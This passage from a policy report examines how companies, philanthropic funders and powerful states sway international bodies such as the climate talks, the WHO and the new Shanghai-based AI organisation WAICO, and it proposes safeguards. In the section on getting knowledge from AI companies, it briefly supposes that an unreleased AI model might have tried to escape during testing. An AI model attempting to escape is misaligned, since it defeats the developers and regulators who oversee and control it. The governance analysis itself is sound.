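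The UN has given Indigenous peoples several standing channels. One is the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which first met in 2002 and has only advisory powers. Governments nominate eight of its 16 expert members, and the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations.

Indigenous representatives helped to draft the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples over more than two decades. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should seek Indigenous peoples' "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws that may affect them. States face no penalty for ignoring the declaration because it is not a treaty.

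In the climate talks, Indigenous organisations are one of nine recognised observer groups, which can attend and make statements but cannot vote. Since 2018 they have had half of the 14 seats on a working group that promotes the use of Indigenous knowledge, and governments hold the rest. The Paris Agreement mentions Indigenous peoples' rights, but only in its preamble, which creates no specific duty. In 2021 governments and foundations promised $1.7 billion to help Indigenous peoples and local communities protect forests. Only about 7 per cent of the first year's spending went directly to their organisations.

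The Arctic Council offers a stronger model. Six Indigenous organisations take part in its meetings alongside the eight member states, which must consult them fully before deciding anything. The organisations have no vote, but because the states decide by consensus, they can stop a proposal by persuading one government to oppose it. In a body that had to impose safeguards, an industry could block them in the same way.

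One of the clearest cases of Indigenous influence over a technology with global effects involved no formal channel. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for later solar geoengineering experiments. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, objected jointly with Swedish environmental groups. They complained that nobody had consulted them and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

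The flight would have released no particles, so it posed little direct danger to the Sámi, and they had a weak case for vetoing it. They had a much better case for a say in the research programme, because using the technology could change the climate their reindeer herding depends on. The researchers could have consulted them before booking the flight. A body that oversees such research could require this kind of consultation, as well as a people's consent before anyone tests a dangerous technology on its land.

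## Limiting the influence of companies and funders

The Sámi could object to the Harvard flight because they already had an organisation to speak for them. Most people threatened by a dangerous technology have no such organisation, while the companies that sell it have lobbyists, lawyers and a strong motive to use them.

### Why small groups organise better than large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost each of four AI companies $500 million and would reduce each person's risk of death by an amount worth $10 to them. The world's 8 billion people would gain $80 billion, 40 times the companies' combined loss. But a company that could raise the chance of defeating the rule by 20 percentage points would save $100 million on average, so it could sensibly spend $50 million trying. A citizen who spends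 an afternoon writing to her government will almost certainly not change the result, and if others win the rule, she benefits without having written.

Higher stakes don't remove the problem. Even if the rule prevented human extinction, her letter would be no more likely to decide the matter.

Another economist, George Stigler, concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to technology companies and expects the largest ones to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

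The theory describes a tendency and has exceptions. Tobacco companies are few, rich and well organised, yet governments adopted a treaty against their products in 2003. People also join campaigns out of conviction, even when their own contribution makes little difference.

### The channels of influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Wei held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. The table lists the six that came up most often.

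| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and remedies, and away from others |
| Lobbying | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research and posts, or lending computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding awkward facts and publicising convenient ones |
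| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Companies can shape the agenda before anyone drafts a rule. For example, they told American officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and they published voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for a law. They also choose how to measure safety. If a company reports only how often its chatbot refuses dangerous questions, officials may never ask what its agents do unsupervised.

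Industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and accounted for 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year. These figures measure access to policymakers, not whether the lobbying succeeded.

Control of information is a particular problem in AI because officials can't inspect a model they don't know exists. A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have most of the data. Officials who argue with them on technical details will usually lose, even if the real question is how much risk to accept.

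Funding can change the share of papers on each side of a debate without changing any researcher's views. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers oppose a safety rule and each researcher writes one paper a year. If a company's grants let those 30 write two papers each, opponents will produce 60 of 130 papers, or 46 per cent. A minister who reads the literature will think experts are almost evenly divided.

The experts disagreed about how much it matters that staff move between government and industry. They mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would help it. But governments can't simply stop hiring from industry, because they need people who have built AI systems.

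The interview counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. Showing the experts a list probably affected their answers. Most of them did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues warn that capture may work differently in international institutions, which they did not study.

Two later studies used written records instead of interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 mechanisms into five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. Including this category is useful because a company can weaken a rule after it passes as well as before. But a company that simply ignores copyright law has not steered a public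 decision, so some of these instances are not capture as defined here. The categories are also hard to apply. The two people who labelled each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

The second part of their sample was 75 Reuters articles. Only about 3 per cent described lobbying, although experts had named it in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews. This is most likely because most lobbying never makes the news.

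*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American rule proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Public comments therefore seem a fairly safe way for officials to hear from companies without being buried in technical references, although the study did not cover private meetings, where companies may be more persuasive.

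### Two opposite accusations about AI

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating dangers to get rules that only they can afford. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, which would make it harder for new companies to compete. One of Wei's experts thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their rivals have to pay for it too.

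Such a company may have sincere allies. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this comparison to AI in 2023, casting people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and the companies that would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

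The companies' lobbying does not fit this accusation very well. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) mentions a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk systems narrowly. A company trying to burden its competitors would have wanted a broad interpretation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly every small developer. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Only three of Wei's interviews discussed using AI policy to hold back competitors. One expert said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a company already needs a billion dollars to train a model.

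The opposite accusation is that companies complain of "capture" to avoid being regulated at all. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these complaints, including those from Andreessen's firm, which invests in many AI start-ups. They cite a study of taxis in Boston, where claims that the taxi industry had captured its regulator helped justify deregulating competitors such as Uber. According to Birhane and colleagues, Andreessen's firm has also helped fund a political group that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

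Companies can use the language of safety for the same purpose. Tran and colleagues summarise research by Yew and Judge, which found that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. A voluntary standard may be worth having, but a company can abandon it when compliance becomes expensive.

Start-ups may still have good reason to complain about a particular rule, and the rule's designer can check by asking who would have to pay for it. The complaint is serious if a licence costs every developer the same, but a rule that exempts all but the few largest companies can hardly protect those companies from small competitors. So far there is more evidence of companies weakening rules than of companies using strict ones to keep competitors out, and for extinction-level risks a rule that is too weak is also the worse mistake.

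### Exclusion, managed contact and disclosure

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty comes closest to excluding an industry. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, to hold those meetings in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. The justification is that the industry's interests cannot be reconciled with public health, because its products kill people who use them as intended.

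Excluding tobacco companies has not kept them away entirely. Reuters reported in 2017 that Philip Morris International had secretly lobbied delegates to the treaty's conferences. Some governments also own tobacco companies, and China's owns the largest in the world. Excluding company representatives does little to limit the influence of owners that attend as member states.

The WHO instead manages contact with other industries through a 2016 framework, which also covers charities, foundations and universities. Before working with an organization, WHO staff must check who it is and assess the risks, and a public register lists the organizations the WHO works with. The WHO refuses all dealings with the tobacco and arms industries, and it cannot take a company's money for a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the result. Industry associations may be able to attend and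 speak at meetings of its governing bodies, but they can't vote. These rules let the WHO ask a vaccine manufacturer how quickly it can increase production without letting the manufacturer decide who should be vaccinated. But they depend heavily on officials to apply them, and those officials may not want to offend a large donor.

The UN climate talks rely on disclosure alone. Starting with the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil (COP30), participants outside government must say who pays for them and confirm that their aims agree with those of the climate convention. The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists* notes that people on government badges are exempt. These include "party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams. An oil executive invited by a government therefore does not have to disclose who is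 paying.

Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* reports that nearly 70 per cent of the fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku came on government badges, including 339 as official members of state delegations. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of people on national delegations at the 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, did not disclose their relationship with the delegation.

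### Counting lobbyists at the climate talks

The best-known counts come from Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants to restrict the industry's access.

| Conference | Kick Big Polluters Out's count |
|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 fossil fuel lobbyists |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 |
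| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602 |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | 103 groups with records of obstructing climate policy, with about 500 delegates |

The jump in 2023 is partly due to better data, because delegates had to state their affiliation for the first time. The Dubai conference that year was also much larger than the others. Between Baku and Belém, the number of lobbyists fell by a tenth, but total attendance fell faster, so the lobbyists' share rose by 12 per cent to about one participant in 25.

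Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) defines a lobbyist as anyone whose delegation or declared employer can reasonably be assumed to want to influence policy in the fossil fuel industry's interests. The count relies on the UN's list of participants, so it misses people who concealed their links. But it also includes everyone who came with certain trade associations, whatever their job. The ten largest of these associations brought 483 people, or 30 per cent of the total, including 60 from Abeeólica, which represents Brazil's wind power industry. The coalition's *KBPO’s fossil fuel lobbyist research Method and FAQ’s* (2025) defends counting such people on the grounds that fossil fuel companies have influence inside the associations. That may be true, but few readers of the headline figure would guess that it includes people from a wind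 power association.

The coalition changed its method for 2026. According to Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), it looked for companies and associations with poor scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates lobbying on climate policy. The list has 60 fossil fuel groups, but also banks, food producers and Amazon. This definition is better in one respect, because it depends on what a group has lobbied for rather than what it sells. But because the method changed, these figures don't show that the number of fossil fuel lobbyists fell between 2025 and 2026.

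Other counts from Antalya differed. Rzeczpospolita's *Szare eminencje na szczycie klimatycznym. Branża naftowa w zakulisowych negocjacjach* (in Polish) reports that an environmental law group counted 700 lobbyists for carbon capture alone, up from 531 the year before. Anderson (2026), in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*, cites a separate count of 50 fossil fuel representatives on Italy's delegation, up from 12.

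The kind of accreditation lobbyists have may matter more than how many attend, because members of a government delegation can enter closed sessions and advise the negotiators. In Belém, 164 of the lobbyists were on official government delegations, and in Antalya the 103 groups had 31 people on such delegations.

These counts don't show that lobbyists changed any decision. The Antalya conference ran two days over and ended without a final document, which an oil company might well have welcomed. But under the consensus rule, a government that exports oil can block a text without help from lobbyists.

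Global Witness' *636 fossil fuel lobbyists granted access* calls for rules like those on tobacco. Brazil, as host in 2025, replied that the move to clean energy requires everyone's involvement, including businesses. Brazil had a point, since oil companies know how to stop methane leaking from their own wells and tobacco companies have no comparable knowledge. But oil company staff could explain this at a public session without joining a government's delegation. The talks would therefore lose very little by removing company staff from delegations and extending the disclosure rule to every badge.

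### Getting knowledge from AI companies without giving them a vote

AI is a harder case than tobacco or oil. Governments learned what they needed to know about cigarettes from doctors, but only the developer of an unreleased AI model knows how it was trained, what went wrong in testing and whether it has tried to escape. A body that refused to speak to AI companies would therefore often be unable to do its job.

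The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers some encouragement. The New Indian Express' *Big Oil lobbyists outnumber climate vulnerable nations at Brazil summit* says that chemical makers faced limits on their role in those talks. Industry engineers sat on the protocol's technical committees and helped identify replacements for the banned chemicals, but governments decided the limits on those chemicals. Some of the companies had a reason to cooperate because they expected to sell the replacements. An AI company has no such reason if a rule would force it to stop a project, so a regulator needs ways to get information from unwilling companies.

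Compulsory disclosure is one way to limit companies' influence. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and fine those that refuse or supply misleading information. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. An international body usually has no such powers. Its founding treaty could require the states where developers are based to collect the information and pass it on, though this would fail if those states did not join.

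Disclosure works only if public evaluators have access to the models and can check what companies report. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release, but it relies largely on companies' voluntary cooperation. A company can stop cooperating after an unwelcome result, so the law should require companies to give evaluators access. Evaluators also need good salaries and a paid waiting period before they can join a company they have tested. Otherwise the best of them will have a reason to stay on good terms with a future employer.

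Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government regulator could keep up with AI. He proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse of AI. Competition between certifiers might produce better tests. But developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards.

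An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests another remedy, which is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings. Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to a random group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the intentions of an AI system, but the lesson about who picks the auditor probably applies to AI too.

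Separate hearings are the simplest safeguard. The WHO's cancer research agency, which judges whether substances cause cancer, lets experts with a conflict of interest share their knowledge with its working groups. They may not draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final judgement. A panel on AI could do the same:

1. The panel decides what evidence would justify a pause before it hears from the company.
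2. The company's engineers answer questions, and independent researchers get equal time to dispute the answers.
3. The engineers leave, and the panel deliberates without them.
4. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the panel publishes each correction with its reply.

Some evidence, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would have to stay secret. The panel could hear it in private and publish a summary. The company heads who briefed the Security Council in September 2026 faced no such procedure.

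### Philanthropic funders and advocacy groups

Foundations can use nearly all the same channels as companies. The Gates Foundation provides roughly a tenth of the WHO's income, much of it for purposes the foundation has chosen, such as eradicating polio. In 2007 the head of the WHO's malaria programme, Arata Kochi, complained in an internal memo that the foundation's money had locked leading malaria scientists into a "cartel" whose members had an interest in protecting one another's work. Other people at the WHO disagreed with him. The foundation has helped to save a great many lives, but that doesn't settle who should choose a public body's priorities.

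Research on existential risk depends on even fewer donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mostly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its grants have reached several of the channels that Wei's experts described:

- It has paid for much of the academic and technical research on catastrophic risks from AI.
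- It funded a programme that placed AI specialists in the offices of members of Congress. Technology companies had paid for similar posts.
- In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.
- In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, the research organisation where Wei was a fellow. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study of capture, although the authors do not name the donors.

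Foundations arguably deserve more trust than companies because they mostly don't profit from the rules they support, but there are exceptions. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of research on existential risk, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. A rule that favoured cautious developers could increase the value of such shares, even if the investor supported it for other reasons. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his stake into a nonprofit. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, now works at the company.

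A funder with no financial interest can still steer a decision by supporting only people who share its beliefs. The example of the 100 researchers also applies if a foundation pays the 30. Carla Zoe Cremer said in 2021 that some colleagues had tried to stop her and Luke Kemp from publishing their criticism of the field, largely because they feared offending funders. This is one person's account, but such fear can discourage criticism even if no funder makes a threat.

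Advocacy groups need the same scrutiny, whichever side they take. A group that campaigns against extinction risks from AI backed the California bill of 2024, and investors in AI companies were among the bill's opponents. Both sides should disclose their donors. If a panel invites ten advocacy groups and one foundation funds seven of them, the panel will hear fewer independent opinions than it thinks. It could ask each group to name every donor that provides more than a tenth of its income, and then avoid inviting too many groups that share a major donor.

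The People's Health Movement's *Who gets to define the future?* calls for excluding corporate and billionaire interests from global decision-making altogether. Excluding them from drafting and voting is sensible. Refusing all their money would set back research on existential risk, because governments have funded so little of it.

Compulsory funding is the safest income for the decision-making body itself. AI developers could pay a levy in proportion to the computing power they use, with no say in how the body spends it. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, but it negotiates the terms with drug companies every five years, which gives them a regular chance to ask for something in return. Writing the levy's formula into the body's founding treaty would deny AI developers that chance. Voluntary gifts could go into a common fund, with each donor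 limited to perhaps 5 per cent of the budget.

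## Limiting the influence of powerful states and blocs

A levy on AI developers would make an international body less dependent on companies, but governments would still control its budget, staff and headquarters. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gives every member state one vote, but in 2002 the United States paid 22 per cent of its budget and threatened to stop paying as it sought to remove the director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said his real offence was trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. Members dismissed him that April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

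Some of the 48 may have agreed that he was a bad manager. Still, inspectors will find it hard to contradict a government that can get their boss sacked.

### How a state can steer a body of equals

A threat to stop paying can also fail. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, although they knew that US law would then cut off 22 per cent of the budget.

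Earmarked funding is a less conspicuous source of influence than voting power. By the early 2020s, compulsory dues covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors specified how most of the rest could be used. They therefore decided which of the WHO's plans were funded, even though each member state had one vote on those plans.

Large states also compete for senior UN posts, because the officials who hold them write first drafts and prepare agendas. By 2025, French citizens had run UN peacekeeping for 28 years, and a series of Chinese diplomats had run the economic and social department for 18 years. UN officials promise not to take instructions from any government. But Wu Hongbo, one of the Chinese diplomats who ran the department, later said on Chinese television that he had ordered a Uyghur activist removed from a UN forum on Indigenous issues, and spoke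 of defending his country's interests.

The country that hosts a body controls visas, and its own officials and experts can attend every meeting cheaply. A state dissatisfied with an existing body can found a rival, and a credible rival gives it bargaining power in the old body. China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing in January 2016, the same month that its long-delayed increase in IMF votes took effect, though the timing may be a coincidence.

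### Aid to members of the Security Council

The best-known evidence that governments pay for influence comes from the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), they studied aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001. Countries that win seats may differ from those that don't, so they compared each country with itself. In simplified form, their model was

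log(aid) = country's usual level + effect of the year + β × (1 if on the Council, otherwise 0).

While a country had a seat on the UN Security Council, the American aid it received rose by 59 per cent and its UN aid by 8 per cent. For a typical developing country, this was about $16 million a year more from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years when newspapers reported heavily on the Council, the increases were $45 million and $8 million.

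Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the UN Security Council and fell back soon after its term ended. This timing makes an innocent explanation less likely, since a lasting friendship with Washington would have kept aid high. Most of the increase in UN aid came through UNICEF, the children's agency, which has always been led by an American.

The study measured money rather than votes, so it can't show that any government changed its position. The United States may have rewarded countries that already agreed with it, or paid them more attention while they were important. Most Council resolutions pass unanimously, which leaves few disputed votes to study. Individual cases are more suggestive. When Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990, an American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be his most expensive "no" vote, and Washington soon cut Yemen's aid.

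Powerful governments can also exert influence through international lenders. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland examined 314 IMF loan arrangements from 1992 to 2008 and found that UN Security Council members got about 30 per cent fewer policy conditions than other borrowers. The United States and European countries have the largest voting shares at the IMF, so this pattern probably reflects both American and European influence.

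Threats may now matter more than aid as a way to influence votes, because the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. In April of that year, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. Before members met in October to decide whether to adopt the plan, the United States threatened its supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia had proposed the delay and some governments had their own objections, so the threats may explain only part of the change.

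### Aid and votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission is a better test in one respect, because its members often split almost evenly. In 2006 they voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman reported in 2012 that Japanese aid was associated with votes for Japan's side. Christian Dippel's *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (2015) also found that aid was related to how members voted.

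An association like this could arise without bribery. Suppose Japan gives fishing countries $20 million each and other countries $10 million each because it has expertise in fisheries. Suppose also that fishing countries favour whaling because they worry that campaigners will target tuna fishing next. Aid and votes would then match perfectly. Following the same country over time removes this problem, but a new government might change the country's position on whaling and its relations with Japan at the same time.

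The studies also can't show that the money achieved its purpose. Lifting the ban requires three-quarters of the votes, which Japan never came close to getting. Buying votes would have been much more worthwhile if a simple majority had been enough. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Opponents of whaling had also recruited friendly countries before the 1982 vote that introduced the ban.

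### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

WAICO, the AI organisation based in Shanghai, shows how these methods might work in a new body. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), and another signed after that, bringing the total to 38.

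Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. It limits WAICO to civilian AI, so military AI is outside its remit. A Council of all members takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The main rules are these:

- **Voting.** Each member has one vote. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend.
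- **Leadership.** The Council elects its chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras expects later rules of procedure to settle the chair's powers.
- **Money.** Members pay dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. The Council can also accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, provided that they don't distort WAICO's purposes.
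- **Entry into force.** Three ratifications are enough.

The voting rule favours small states. China has 1 vote in 38, although by ordinary estimates it has more than 40 per cent of the members' combined population. If all members vote, a decision needs 26 votes, so China would need 12 allies to block it. China gave itself a much stronger position in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it can block major decisions alone because they need 75 per cent of the votes and it has about 27 per cent.

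Low attendance would change the arithmetic. With only 26 members in the room and none abstaining, 18 could pass a decision, which is fewer than half the membership. (Magliveras calculates that 13 could have done so among the original 29, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

The three-ratification rule is a bigger weakness. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The Russian news site Klerk.ru reported that a Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November. If only one other country had joined them, China and Russia could outvote it and write the financial regulations and rules of procedure before most members had a vote. Waiting until half the signatories had ratified would avoid this but cause perhaps a year's delay.

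### Whose interests WAICO serves

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The need is real, since a UN envoy estimates that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 of the specialised chips on which AI runs (Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026)). The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). A minister might reasonably find this offer more useful than the three-minute speeches they had heard in Geneva ten days earlier.

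Members also have a good reason not to depend only on American suppliers. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová says that rapidly changing US policies on access to AI models make China look like the more predictable partner.

Critics accept that members will benefit but expect China to gain influence in return. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing is moving from building infrastructure to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 says WAICO could do this without binding anyone, by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks so that members promote China's approach in more influential forums. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, similarly argues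 that WAICO doesn't need authority to affect how countries use AI.

WAICO also plans to match members that need AI services with suppliers, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains. China is by far the strongest AI developer among the members, so the matching could become a sales channel for Chinese companies. Cronin, an American security analyst, warns of a "tech trap" for countries that adopt Chinese systems.

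The trap would be weaker than he suggests if the models have open weights, which users can download and modify. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing, whereas an American company can cut off access to a closed model. The government would still depend on others for chips, updates and trained engineers.

Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. If its 38 members voted together, they would supply more than half of the 65 votes needed to block an important resolution in the General Assembly. But the members include Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which have their own interests, and Vietnam, which disputes China's claims in the South China Sea. It is too early to know whether they will vote together.

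Russia is a founding member of WAICO, but even there Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian council of experts on the BRICS countries, is unsure whom it will benefit. She asks in Kommersant whether it will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or widen Chinese influence, though it could easily do both.

### Rules that would help settle the question

WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance in August 2026, according to SESEC. Five provisions would make it much harder for China to control the organisation:

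1. The Council elects the head of the Secretariat, and nobody from the host country may hold the post for the first two terms.
2. Gifts from a government and from its country's companies count together towards one published limit.
3. The matching service lists suppliers from every country, including non-members, and publishes the contracts.
4. Independent evaluators test all the models on offer for dangerous abilities and publish the results, whoever made the model.
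5. China guarantees visas to every delegate and to accredited journalists and critics.

The fourth matters most for catastrophic risk. Blablová notes that some studies found leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging rigorous testing. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). If such a department depended on the host country for its staff and budget, it would be a poor judge of that country's models.

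If China accepted all five provisions, its claim to serve the Global South would be far more convincing. Refusing the second or third would suggest that it wanted a market and a bloc of votes.

### American and European influence

The same questions are awkward for Western governments. The table compares WAICO with two older bodies.

| | WAICO | World Bank | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Shanghai | Washington | Geneva |
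| Votes | One per member | Mostly by financial stake; the United States has about 16% | One per member |
| Head | Elected chair; leadership unsettled in August 2026 | A US citizen every time so far | Elected by members in a secret ballot |
| Money beyond dues or capital | Gifts, if the Council approves | Donor funds for chosen purposes | Voluntary gifts, mostly earmarked |

Formally, WAICO is more equal than the World Bank. Every head of the IMF has been European. But both bodies have published accounts and faced public criticism for much longer than WAICO has, which makes their biases easier to find.

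Europe also has an advantage in numbers, because the European Union's 27 members have 14 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly and about 5.5 per cent of the world's people, and they often agree on a position beforehand. But the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International notes that the EU has a single vote in the assembly of the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier for blind people to get books they can read. Africa's 54 states could fairly ask why a bloc with a common market and trade policy should ever have 27 votes.

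When the United States leaves an international body, it gives up its vote, but its departure still affects the remaining members. After losing its largest donor, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and its staff by nearly a quarter. China promised the WHO $500 million over five years. The remaining members also became freer to act. In May 2025, after the United States had abandoned negotiations on a pandemic agreement, they adopted it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

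The American government has recognized this disadvantage before, when it rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly because China had become the largest contributor while the agency was working on AI standards. The United States is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. China's ambassador has invited it to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China risks little by making the offer, since Washington rejects global AI governance, but accepting would give the United States a vote on the missing rules.

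### When one country speaks for its neighbours

When countries share a regional seat, one of them can dominate the others. India shares an IMF seat with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. Their director must cast all four countries' votes together, and India has well over half of them. India can therefore choose the director alone, so the other three have no voting power within the group, much like Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries also share a seat, but they take turns filling it.

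Another remedy is to let the whole membership elect each region's representatives. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecoms, does this for its Council. In November 2026 its members filled the five seats for Eastern Europe and northern Asia with Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Russia, by far the region's largest country, is not among them. However, this method also lets outsiders keep out a country that its neighbours want.

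A government may represent its own people as poorly as a large country represents its neighbours. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the UN let the ousted government's ambassador keep the country's seat for years. WAICO accepted Myanmar as a founding member without any such dispute over who represented the country.

Selling a vote can make this worse, because a ruler may keep the money. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith compared temporary members of the Security Council with similar countries that didn't serve. In the four years after a term began, the members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent relative to the others, and the gap was widest for countries that weren't democracies. They argue that aid given for votes helps unaccountable leaders stay in power. Comparing similar countries can't rule out other differences between them, but the result is a good reason not to assume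 that a poor country benefits when its government is paid for its vote.

### Safeguards and their costs

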